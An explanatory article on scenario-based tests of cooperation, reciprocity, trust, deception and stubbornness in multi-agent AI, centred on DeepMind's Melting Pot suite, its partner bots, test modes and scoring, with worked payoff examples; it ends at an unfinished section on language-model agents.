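# Testing cooperation, reciprocity, trust, deception and stubbornness in learned multi-agent systems with scenario-based tests

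## What a scenario-based test of social behaviour is

A scenario-based test of social behaviour puts a trained AI agent into a small game with partners it has never met to see how it treats them. The tester has built the partners beforehand and knows how they behave. For example, one may always cooperate, while another cooperates until someone cheats it and then stops for good. The tester judges whether the agent cooperates, returns favours, trusts, deceives or refuses to yield, based on what it does with each partner and the reward it earns. Researchers developed the method for agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and have since applied it to agents built on large language models. The best-known collection of such tests is Melting Pot, which the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released in 2021.

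### Learned agents and strangers

A learned agent acquires its behaviour through training instead of following rules that someone wrote for it. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a program acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on everything it has observed so far. When the world has several players, the agent needs partners to train with, and the easiest partners to supply are copies of itself. In self-play, an agent trains only with its own copies or with agents that learn alongside it. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero trained this way.

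Self-play produces strong players, but they come to rely on habits that new partners may not share. Two cooks who share a kitchen must settle who fetches the onions and who serves the soup. Either arrangement works, but a pair that trains together will fall into one by accident and then depend on it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reprints scores from the cooking game Overcooked V2 that show the effect of changing partners. On one kitchen layout, self-play agents averaged 172 points with the partner they had trained with and 36 with agents from other runs of the same training program. On another layout, the average fell from 145 to −81. Selfishness cannot explain the drop, because both players receive the same reward.

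Better methods can close most of this gap. Chirra and colleagues had language models write the policies as code. On the first layout, policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions scored 196 with one another, against 200 with their own partners. On a third layout, a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the self-play agents, which scored 154 with their own partners, against 134 for Fable's policies. But with partners from other runs, the self-play agents scored minus 55, while Fable's policies still scored 134.

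Other branches of machine learning guard against this by testing on material held back from training, such as new photographs for an image classifier. For agents that interact with other agents, the held-back material has to include agents they did not meet in training. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's announcement of the suite, distinguishes two ways the world can differ from training. The physical surroundings may change, as when a self-driving car meets new weather or lighting, or the other road users may behave differently. The announcement describes the second as at least as important as the first, and much less studied.

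### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

Sharing a kitchen requires only coordination. Trust and reciprocity become important in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the current Melting Pot, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

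Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating. Game theorists also require that twice the reward for mutual cooperation exceed the temptation payoff plus the sucker's payoff (here 6 against 5). Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating.

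When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did before. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited people to submit programs for this repeated game and played them all against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Both were won by tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

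That double victory may show less about tit-for-tat than its fame suggests. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repetitions, so another program might well have won the original tournament with different random numbers. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original mix of entrants had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. A strategy's score in a repeated game depends on its opponents as well as on the strategy itself.

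Axelrod's contests had one feature of a scenario-based test, since each entry had to play against programs its author had never seen. But the opponents were whatever programs people submitted. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, traces the line of work from these tournaments through studies of classic learning algorithms and work on agents with deep neural networks to contests between language-model agents. Melting Pot belongs to the deep-learning stage, and its designers deliberately chose the other players that an agent meets.

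### Environment plus partner bots

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) summarises the design as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the environment, and the background population is the set of partner bots.

The environment ("substrate") is the game without its players: the map, the objects on it, the rules and the rewards. It is a partially observable Markov game, which means that each player sees only part of the situation, what happens next depends on all the players' actions and partly on chance, and each player receives its own reward. The agents have to learn the rules by playing. The tester supplies the partner bots (the "background population"), most of them trained with special rewards that bring out the behaviour the tester wants. The agents under test form the "focal population".

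Developers may train their agents in the bare environment for as long as they like and by any method, but not on the scenarios themselves. The agents therefore enter a scenario already knowing the terrain and the rewards, but not the bots. If an agent does well with its training partners and badly in a scenario, the tester can attribute the difference to the unfamiliar bots, because everything else is familiar.

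Learning stops when the test begins. An agent can still respond to its partner, because its policy takes the whole history of the episode into account. For example, it may cooperate twice, then defect for the rest of the episode because its partner defected. But any such response must already be part of the policy it learned in training.

The arrangement also makes new tests easier to create, because a new set of bots turns an existing game into a new problem, while a new test of a single-player agent usually requires a new game. The first release had 21 environments and more than 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) raised this to over 50 environments and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles, such as predator and prey. The software page for Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* still describes the aim as testing "cooperation,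 competition, deception, reciprocation, trust, stubbornness and so on".

### Visitors, residents and per-capita return

Scenarios mix tested agents and partner bots in different proportions. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, and the scenario usually tests whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions and act on them. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of dealing with one another holds up when a few unfamiliar bots join them. Leibo and colleagues explain the different mixtures with the example of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or will one day fill the roads.

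The eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma has scenarios of both kinds. In one, a single tested agent visits seven grim reciprocators, bots that cooperate until someone defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode. In another, six tested agents are joined by two bots that always defect. The six would do best to keep cooperating with each other while defecting against the bots, which requires them to keep track of what each player has done. The two-player games fit neither definition, since one agent meets one bot.

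The 2021 version also had a mode called universalization, which used no bots. The tester gives every player a copy of one trained policy to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way. This exposes agents that have specialised too far. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one type of agent did well in training and in the ordinary scenarios but poorly when all the players were copies of one individual, because some individuals had learned jobs that were useful only if others did the rest. The current software page no longer lists universalization among the aims.

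The main score in all these modes is the per-capita return: add up the reward that each tested agent expects to earn over an episode and divide by the number of tested agents. In symbols, for a game with n players of whom m are under test,

R̄ = (c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + cₙRₙ) / m

Here Rᵢ is the expected total reward of player i, and cᵢ is 1 if that player is a tested agent and 0 if it is a bot, so the sum excludes the bots' rewards. The per-capita return is the visitor's own total when there is one visitor, and the average of the six residents' totals when there are six residents.

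Because per-capita return leaves out the bots' rewards, agents can score highly by exploiting them. In one scenario of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the bot nearly always cooperates, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest return is to defect every time, so a high score there is a sign of exploitation. Per-capita return measures how well the tested agents did for themselves, and it is evidence about cooperation or trust only if one knows which bots they faced. The designers could not use everyone's total reward instead, because that total is always zero in a purely competitive game. They suggest tracking the bots' rewards as a secondary measure, to detect agents that do well by making the bots do worse.

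The first experiments showed that scenarios reveal weaknesses that training scores do not. Leibo and colleagues trained some "prosocial" agents on the group's average reward instead of their own. In two of the games, these agents scored about as well in training as self-interested agents but performed closer to random play in the scenarios. One of the two was the Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives the highest reward but a player gets nothing if the partner backs out. The prosocial agents had trained only with others who cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them. The cooks failed for a different reason, since they wanted the same thing as their partners and still got in each other's way.

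### How a walk around a map becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

Many of Melting Pot's tests of reciprocity and trust belong to a family of games with names such as "Prisoner's Dilemma in the matrix". Players choose to cooperate or defect by walking around a map and picking up items, green for cooperation and red for defection. An encounter occurs when one player hits another with a beam. A player can see its own collection but not the other's, though it can watch which items the other tries to collect within its limited field of view.

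At the encounter the game turns each collection into a mixed strategy, that is, a set of weights on the available choices. The weight on a choice is the number of items of that kind divided by the total number of items:

weight on cooperate = cooperate items / all items

The game then multiplies each of the four possible payoffs by the two players' weights for that combination and adds up the results. The players receive this average payoff directly, with no random draw.

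Suppose two players meet after each has collected five cooperate items. Every player starts with one item of each kind, so both now hold six cooperate items and one defect item, and both play cooperate with weight 6/7 and defect with weight 1/7. The reward of either player is

(6/7 × 6/7 × 3) + (6/7 × 1/7 × 0) + (1/7 × 6/7 × 5) + (1/7 × 1/7 × 1) = 139/49 ≈ 2.84

They have only cooperated and still fall short of 3, because they started with a defect item. The same arithmetic gives the other cases, if a defector is a player who has collected five defect items.

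| The two players | Payoff in the plain game | Reward after five items each |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 2.84 each |
| One defects | 5 to the defector, 0 to the cooperator | 4.16 and 0.59 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1.41 each |

The dilemma remains but is milder, since defecting against a cooperator gains 1.33 rather than the 2 it gains in the plain game. A player can move closer to pure cooperation or pure defection by collecting more items of that type (after twenty cooperate items each, the reward for mutual cooperation rises to 2.95), but this leaves less time for further encounters. Cooperation in these games is therefore a matter of degree, and a player who collects equal numbers of both items plays each choice with weight one half.

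After an encounter, both players leave the map for 5 steps in the two-player version and 50 in the eight-player version, and their collections return to one of each item. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a one-in-ten chance of ending after every further 100. Trained agents in the two-player version usually have more than 50 encounters per episode, and they cannot tell which will be the last. A player who knew would have nothing to lose by defecting in that encounter, which is also why Axelrod hid the length of the matches in his second tournament.

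Scores from the two releases cannot be compared directly. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation payoff was 4, players started with no items, and the player who earned less in an encounter sat out for 200 steps.

### The same test in words

An agent built on a language model reads and writes text, so its tests need a text-based world. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced Concordia, a software library that provides one. A program called the game master sends each player a description of what that player observes, reads the player's intended action, and determines the result.

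Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, adapted Melting Pot's design to LLM-based agents for a public contest held in 2024. They kept the split between environment and partner bots, as well as the visitor and resident modes. The environments included haggling over a price, agreeing on a pub and organising collective action by workers. They changed the scoring, however. Their protocol admits only scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goal by finding gains for both sides, and it bases the score on the share of players who end up cooperating. An agent therefore can't earn a high score from a bot that always cooperates, as it can in Melting Pot. Contestants also had to design their agents without knowing the final scenarios, so an agent might do poorly because it misread the situation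 as well as because it failed to get along with its partners.

Such tests have a practical use because language-model agents now deal with one another on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's employees in San Francisco, AI models acted for both buyer and seller in every deal. Such an agent meets counterparts that its developer did not choose. Smith and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks do not cover this case, because they either keep the partners fixed or make the agents purely competitive.

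In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two Melting Pot environments with hidden rules that change from one episode to the next, and had eight recent language models play them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In the game about harvesting a shared orchard, each team had either five copies of one model or five different models, with no partner bots, and every team eventually stripped the orchard bare. Because all five players were adjusting to one another at once, it is hard to say how any one of them would have treated a partner whose behaviour stayed fixed.

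## Choosing what to measure and building the partners

To test how an agent treats a partner with fixed behaviour, a tester must decide what to record, build the partner, and choose how many tested agents and partner bots to put in the game. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a score that has little to do with the behaviour being tested.

### From a word to an outcome

Testers have to measure traits such as trust and stubbornness through outcomes, because simulations don't record them directly. The three main kinds of outcome are the reward that players earn, the number of times they perform some act, and the change in an agent's behaviour when only its partner changes.

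In Coins, a two-player game in Melting Pot 2.0, reward can be a misleading measure of reciprocity. Coins of two colours appear in a room, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. A cooperator collects only its own colour, and a defector collects everything. Suppose a tester pairs an agent with a bot that always cooperates and, in separate episodes, with a bot that always defects. Agapiou and colleagues note that taking every coin earns the most against either bot. An agent that repaid each bot in kind would therefore earn less than one that took every coin, so a tester who looked only at reward would rank the reciprocating agent lower.

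An agent can also earn a high reward without the ability being tested. In some scenarios of Collaborative Cooking, Melting Pot's version of the kitchen game, an agent that chose its actions at random outscored every trained agent. The bots were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Counting acts measures behaviour more directly. Melting Pot's environments register events, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam, and an event can depend on who was involved and where. A tester can use them to count gifts, cleaning, punishments or stolen coins. But a count taken only with cooperators cannot distinguish a reciprocator from an agent that is kind to everybody, since neither takes a cooperator's coins. The same act can also serve different purposes. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game,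 a player may freeze another with a beam to punish them or to get to the berries first.

The remaining option is to measure the same act with two partners and subtract:

partner effect = (rate of the act with partner A) − (rate of the act with partner B)

For Coins, the rate could be the fraction of the partner's coins within reach that the agent takes. The greedy agent takes all of them from both bots, so its partner effect is 1 − 1 = 0. The agent that is kind to everybody also gets 0. A reciprocator takes nearly all of the defector's coins and none of the cooperator's, so its effect is close to 1. Skill, knowledge of the map and general greed are the same in both sets of episodes, so they cancel out. This makes the partner effect the strongest evidence of a social behaviour, because an agent can earn a large reward or get a high count without adjusting its behaviour to its partner.

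The subtraction works only if nothing else changes along with the partner. Suppose the tester had used a simpler rate, the fraction of the agent's collected coins that are in the partner's colour. A cooperating bot leaves all the coins in the agent's colour for the agent, while a defecting bot competes for them. If the two players are equally quick, one-third of the coins a greedy agent collects are in the partner's colour when it plays the cooperator, and one-half when it plays the defector. The subtraction would then show an effect of one-sixth, even though the agent treats both partners identically.

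The direction of an agent's response to its partners also matters. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) describes the winning entry in a 2023 competition, a set of hand-written rules. In Clean Up, one of the competition's games, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The entry's two main cleaners left to eat when they had recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). These agents responded to their partners, but they cleaned less when others cleaned more, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

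The table gives one possible comparison for each of the five behaviours, using environments and bots from Melting Pot. Melting Pot scores by reward, but the last column gives an act to compare between the two kinds of partner.

| Behaviour | Environment | Partners to compare | Outcome to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Coop Mining: mining gold takes two players, mining iron takes one | Bots that mine only gold; bots that mine only iron | Share of the agent's mining attempts that go to gold |
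| Reciprocity | Coins | A bot that always cooperates; a bot that always defects | Share of the partner's coins within reach that the agent takes |
| Trust | Commons Harvest: Partnership: two players guard an orchard with two entrances | Bots that guard one entrance and harvest with restraint; bots that are quick to attack others | Time the agent spends at one entrance, leaving the other to its partner |
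| Deception | Running with Scissors: rock, paper, scissors with items that players collect in view of each other | A bot that counters what it sees the agent collect; a bot that always plays rock | How often the agent openly collects one item and then switches to another |
| Stubbornness | Bach or Stravinsky: both players want to match, but each prefers a different match | A bot that always picks its own favourite; a bot that copies the agent's last choice | Share of encounters in which the agent sticks to its own favourite |

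### Which environments go with which behaviour

For the original release, Leibo and colleagues drew up a chart of the 21 environments and the social concepts that each one involves. It has no row for cooperation as such. For the other four behaviours, they marked these environments:

| Concept | Number | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 11 | Clean Up; Commons Harvest: Open and Partnership; Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken; Territory: Open and Rooms; Stag Hunt; Allelopathic Harvest; Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction and Metabolic Cycles |
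| Deception | 6 | Running with Scissors (two-player and eight-player); Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken; Bach or Stravinsky; Allelopathic Harvest |
| Trust and partnership | 5 | Commons Harvest: Partnership; Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken; Stag Hunt; Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction |
| Stubbornness | 4 | Territory: Open and Rooms; Bach or Stravinsky; Allelopathic Harvest |

They warn that the marks are only "a rough guide" and not a serious attempt at a theory of social situations. The warning is justified because a mark applies to a whole environment, while the most rewarding behaviour depends on the bots. Clean Up has a mark for reciprocity, but in one of its scenarios four bots clean the river whatever anyone else does, so the visitors do best by eating apples and contributing nothing. An average over all the "reciprocity" environments would include many scenarios like this one.

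The labels also depend on who draws up the list. Trivedi and colleagues made their own list for the four environments in the contest. They kept stubbornness for Allelopathic Harvest but listed neither reciprocity nor deception, and they left trust out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They call the list non-exhaustive, so a missing label does not mean they thought it didn't apply. Still, the labels are best read as what the designers hope for in an environment, and a tester has to check them against what agents do there. Melting Pot's software also tags individual scenarios, and the project's release notes, Google DeepMind's *Releases*, include "Improve scenario tags" among the changes.

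### Building the bots

The designer of a bot starts with a description of the behaviour and looks for a reward that will produce it. This is much easier than the problem the tested agents face, because the designer can reward a bot for any event in the simulation, including events no player can see, while the tested agents have to learn from the pixels on their screen and the game's own reward. To get peaceful bots for Commons Harvest, an apple-picking game, the designers penalised them for using the beam that knocks other players out.

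Building partners for Commons Harvest: Partnership was harder, because the game was meant to test a kind of trust that the designers did not know how to train. Two players share an orchard with an entrance on each side, and each has to rely on the other to guard one entrance and not to strip the trees. The designers put invisible tiles down the middle of the orchard and penalised the bots for crossing them. Each bot learned to stay in its own half, guard it and harvest it sparingly, as agents already did when they had an orchard to themselves. The bots keep this habit during the test, when the penalty no longer applies. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these "good partners" do not understand trust themselves, but this doesn't matter for the test as long as an agent that trusts them can rely on them.

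Designers can also shape a bot's behavior without giving it a special reward. One way is to choose which bots it trains with. In Territory, where players claim walls by painting them, the aggressive bots trained on the game's ordinary reward, but alongside others that earned extra for attacking. They learned to fight while still claiming walls. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers trained a larger set of bots and picked those that happened to plant more green berries or more red ones. For Collaborative Cooking, they got a mediocre cook by using a skilled one from an earlier point in its training.

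Behaviour that depends on what the partner does, such as "clean only if others are cleaning", is hard to produce with a single reward. For this the designers built what they call puppets. They first train one neural network to pursue several simple goals, each based on an event in the game. During training the goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following the current one. Inside the network are several basic policies, and the goal determines how to mix them:

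π(a | x) = α₁(g) π₁(a | x) + α₂(g) π₂(a | x) + … + αₖ(g) πₖ(a | x)

Here x is what the bot has observed, a is a possible action, and g is the current goal. Each π is a basic policy that gives the probability of taking action a. The weights α depend on the goal and add up to 1. The network learns which policies serve which goal.

A short Python program then chooses the goals with rules of the form "if this event, run that behaviour". One bot in Coins follows a rule that would fit this form. It cooperates until the other player takes three of its coins within 150 steps, defects for the next 150 steps, and then cooperates again. The network moves the bot around the map, and the program contains the social rule. The tester can therefore state exactly what should make the bot change its behaviour, which would be difficult if the bot had learned to reciprocate.

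### Checking that the bots work

The bots are also learned agents, so they can fail with unfamiliar agents just as the tested agents can. The designers try to prevent this during training. For example, they trained the specialists in rock, paper and scissors alongside "free" bots that pursued the game's ordinary reward, because the tested agents would probably behave similarly. The free bots usually do not appear in the scenario.

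Afterwards the designers run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some from the same training run and some from elsewhere. They reject any candidate that fails to do what its special reward encourages. This check will catch a bot that has learned the wrong thing, but it can miss one that fails only occasionally. A bot that fails in one episode out of twenty has a 60 per cent chance of completing 10 episodes without failing, and a 21 per cent chance of completing 30. The check also cannot include the agents that the bot will eventually meet. It is therefore safest to record what the bots do during the test as well, and to confirm that the reciprocators reciprocated.

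In the 2021 version of the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, once a player cheated a grim reciprocator, that bot defected on everyone, including other bots, which then began to defect as well. Leibo and colleagues expected all the bots to be defecting after a short while. A visitor would then face seven defectors whatever it did, so its later behaviour would give no information about how it treats reciprocators.

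Bots can also do exactly what the designer specified and still make a poor test, because an agent can score well against them without showing the behaviour being tested. Hidden Agenda is a game in which one player, the impostor, secretly works against a crew that can vote it out. Agapiou and colleagues describe the crew bots in the scenario that tests the impostor as not particularly good at voting or at detecting impostors, so an agent could win by chasing down the crew, with little need to mislead anyone. In Gift Refinements, a token triples when one player gives it to another, so both can gain if each trusts the other to give something back. But the generous bots in several scenarios keep giving even if they get nothing in return, so an agent that only takes will do well.

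A scenario can also be too hard to show differences between agents. In one Clean Up scenario, three bots eat apples and never clean. Self-interested agents trained directly on this scenario did no better than an agent that acted at random. When even direct training does not help, we can learn little from a low score by an agent that meets the bots for the first time.

Some faults are ordinary programming errors. One scenario in the 2023 contest mistakenly used a "nice" variant of the intended bot, and another was an exact duplicate of its neighbour, so the same test counted twice. Google DeepMind corrected both in a later release. An earlier release fixed a fault that made puppets share their internal state, which could have let one bot's experience affect another's behaviour. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, an index of the software's versions, lists a still earlier fix for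 bots that received incorrect timesteps, the information a player gets at each step. Such errors are hard to spot from the scores alone, because a scenario with the wrong bot still produces a plausible number.

### Choosing the mode

The mode determines how much of an agent's score depends on the bots. In resident mode, when one bot joins seven tested agents in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it is only one of seven possible partners for each of them, so most of their reward comes from how they treat one another. A lone visitor meets only bots, so visitor mode is better for measuring how partners affect an agent. Trivedi and colleagues argue that agents need to do well in resident mode too, because many policies that work for a few individuals fail when large numbers adopt them.

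Sometimes a pair of modes reveals more than either does alone. In Territory: Rooms, one scenario puts eight tested agents with a bot that does nothing, and another puts one tested agent with eight such bots. A group that scores well in the first may simply have carried on as usual. If its members then fail to claim the empty map in the second, they probably never noticed the idle bot in the first. (The number of tested agents changes along with the number of bots, so this is not a pure partner effect.)

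In resident mode, it is also unclear whether getting rid of a stranger counts as success. In one contest episode, two tested agents worked together to kill the only bot and then shared its territory. The winning entry had a routine that made such teamwork easier in this game. Its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and paint shots, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider. Trivedi and colleagues call the killing anti-social. Yet according to the notes to a 2021 scenario in Territory: Open, the right response to a bot that claims too much land is often to attack it early, so that the residents can divide the land. Per-capita return rewards the attack in both cases. A tester who regards exclusion as a failure has to measure it separately, for example through the bots' own reward.

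The universalization mode of 2021 used copies of a single agent, with no strangers. One game it was applied to was Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, in which players carry molecules around to keep two food-producing cycles running. Both cycles need energy, which gradually runs out, and players can make more only by combining by-products of the two. Agents trained with OPRE, a method designed for games with several players, failed in this mode because they had specialised too far.

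A simple calculation suggests why the ordinary scenarios, where the tester draws each tested agent separately from the trained group, missed the problem. Suppose half of a trained group has learned to run only cycle A and the other half only cycle B. The tester puts four of these agents with bots that run cycle A, so at least one of the four has to run cycle B. The chance that at least one can is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent, so the four usually succeed even though none of them can adapt. With copies of a single agent, there is always one cycle that no agent runs.

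Universalization uses no bots, so developers could easily train for it, and it would then no longer test how agents cope with something new. Leibo and colleagues included it anyway because it helps to diagnose failures. Another objection is that specialising is often efficient, so a team shouldn't be penalised for dividing up the work. They agree that it can be efficient, but want agents to divide the work during the episode, in response to what the others are doing. The result should carry little weight for a developer who always deploys the same complete team, and more for one who doesn't know which agents will end up together.

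## Testing cooperation

An agent cooperates when it takes a loss or passes up a gain and the group is better off as a result. *CoopEval* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns 0. Whatever the partner does, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

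Coordination doesn't require this sacrifice. In Melting Pot's Pure Coordination game, two players who meet earn a reward only if they have collected the same colour, so neither can gain by letting the other down. A game tests cooperation rather than coordination if a player would earn more by withholding its contribution while everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of the Stag Hunt, where, in the 2021 version, a player whose partner hunts stag earns 4 by joining in and 2 by hunting hare. An agent may choose hare because it doubts its partner, so a low score in the Stag Hunt is weak evidence of selfishness. *CoopEval* includes a Stag Hunt for comparison, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag, although they would have earned more by hunting it together.

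### Cleaning the river and sparing the last apple

Melting Pot has one well-known environment for each half of the definition. In Clean Up, players give up reward to provide a public good, something that benefits everyone, whoever provides it. Seven players share an orchard and a nearby river, and each apple is worth 1 point. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate, which slows the growth of apples and, beyond a certain level of pollution, stops it. Players can clean the river only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no points. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow best when two players clean at once. The other five can then eat, so each player does better as one of those five than as a cleaner.

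In Commons Harvest, cooperation means passing up a gain. Players pick apples, again worth 1 point each, and a picked apple may grow back. The chance of this depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
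| None | 0 | Never |

In the 2021 version an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a patch with one apple left was nearly useless for a while, and a patch with none was lost for good. A player alone on the map would have no reason to eat the last apple until the episode was nearly over. With others around, it may be better to eat it before someone else does. Suppose a player who spares the last apple will later eat five apples from the recovered patch, provided nobody takes the last one first. If each of six other players has a one-in-four chance of taking it, the apple survives with probability (3/4)⁶, or about 0.18. Sparing it is worth 5 × 0.18, or 0.9 apples on average, while eating it is worth 1.

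A player can therefore strip a patch out of well-founded distrust as well as greed. Punishment is just as ambiguous. In both Commons Harvest: Open scenarios of Melting Pot 2.0, two bots that harvest without restraint join five tested agents. The designers recommend that the five avoid stripping the patches and hit the bots with the beam whenever they come too close. A tester who counted beam hits as hostility would give a lower score to the agents that protected the apples.

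### Partners who always clean and partners who never do

The Clean Up scenario already mentioned shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the bots. Its three visitors do best by leaving the work to four altruists, bots that clean no matter what anyone else does. Leibo and colleagues found that self-interested agents trained directly on this scenario earned 722.6 points each, while the best of the agents that met the bots for the first time earned 380.3.

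A high score here doesn't show that agents are cooperative. It doesn't show that they are selfish either, because the river already has more cleaners than it needs, and visitors who helped would give up apples without producing many more. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the group's total is highest when the visitors eat. The scenario tests whether agents notice that their help isn't needed, but an agent that never cleans will also pass. Self-interested agents trained with OPRE earned 330.6 with the altruists. In a group of their own kind they earned 0.0, because the apples did not grow.

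The other scenario reverses the situation: three bots that never clean join four tested agents. If the four want apples, they have to do all the cleaning and then watch the free riders eat some of what grows. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four clean at the same time, so that more apples appear than the free riders can finish before the cleaners get back. Agents that never clean earn nothing here, which makes this scenario a useful companion to the one with altruists. An agent that does well in both must be able to clean and must also be able to stop. (Other scenarios use bots that clean only if others do, and these are tests of reciprocity.)

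### What to record besides reward

For Clean Up, the tester should also measure how much pollution each agent removes. This is better than measuring time spent cleaning, since an agent can use the cleaning action where there is nothing to clean. The tester should keep a separate figure for each agent, because a group can cooperate even when many of its members individually do not. In the 2021 experiments, one type of agent trained with a method called V-MPO on the group's shared reward earned 188.6 points per player in its own group. In universalization mode, with seven copies of one individual, the average fell to 13.5, probably because some individuals had learned to clean and others to eat.

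In Commons Harvest, the tester can record how often an agent that could reach the last apple of a patch left it alone. It makes sense to ignore the end of the episode, when sparing the apple no longer helps anyone, and to note whether other players were close enough to take it. The number of living patches at the end gives a rough check on how well the whole group cooperated.

The bots' returns are worth recording too, and Leibo and colleagues also measured how equally the bots shared them. For m bots with returns r₁ to rₘ, counting negative returns as zero, the equality measure is

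Q = 1 − (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2m × sum of all rᵢ)

If four bots earn 10 each, Q is 1. If one earns 40 and the rest nothing, the differences add up to 240 and Q is 1 − 240/320, or 0.25. On average, the bots earned more alongside agents trained on shared reward than alongside self-interested ones. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, the bots earned much more but their earnings were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a cooperative agent to exploit.

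None of these measures is enough by itself. For example, the altruists in Clean Up eat very little, so their returns stay low even if the visitors cooperate fully. To test the definition directly, one could rerun each scenario with an idle player in the agent's place. If the other players earn less without the agent, and the agent could have earned more by contributing less, then the agent was cooperating.

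### Selfish and shared-reward training in 2021

The agents trained on shared reward are the "prosocial" agents that defectors exploited in the Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues used each of three learning methods (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE) to train both prosocial and self-interested agents. The networks were small by present standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the average return per tested agent as a range from the worst method to the best.

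| Situation | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, own group | 0.0 | 36.9 to 188.6 |
| Clean Up, with four altruists | 91.5 to 330.6 | 290.7 to 380.3 |
| Clean Up, with three free riders | 0.0 | 3.5 to 28.4 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, own group | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51.2 to 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, with two greedy bots among 16 players | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16.4 to 24.5 |
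| Commons Harvest: Open, with six greedy bots among 16 players | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13.4 |

In Commons Harvest, the self-interested agents earned about half as much as a group that acted at random, which got 30.0, because random players leave more apples on the trees. Agents trained on shared reward learned restraint and earned three to four times as much as the self-interested ones. Two greedy bots eliminated most of this advantage by eating the apples the restrained agents had left, and with six bots, the restrained agents did worse than the greedy ones.

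The same thing happened in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Shared-reward agents earned between 18.6 and 22.8 in their own groups. When two defectors joined six of them, their average fell to between 6.2 and 6.6, slightly below the 7.0 to 7.4 that self-interested agents earned in the same scenario.

In Clean Up, only shared-reward agents clearly beat random play. Agapiou and colleagues found the same with the larger suite, where shared-reward training also gave the best results in Commons Harvest: Open, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. But across the whole suite, it did worse than self-interested training in both sets of experiments. This is partly because an agent rewarded for everyone's work has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it may settle into doing very little. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, OPRE agents scored 237.9 in their own group when trained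 on their own reward and only 5.1 when trained on the group's. A low score for a "prosocial" agent can mean that others exploited it or that it never learned the game, and telling which requires a record of what it did.

### Language-model agents in 2026

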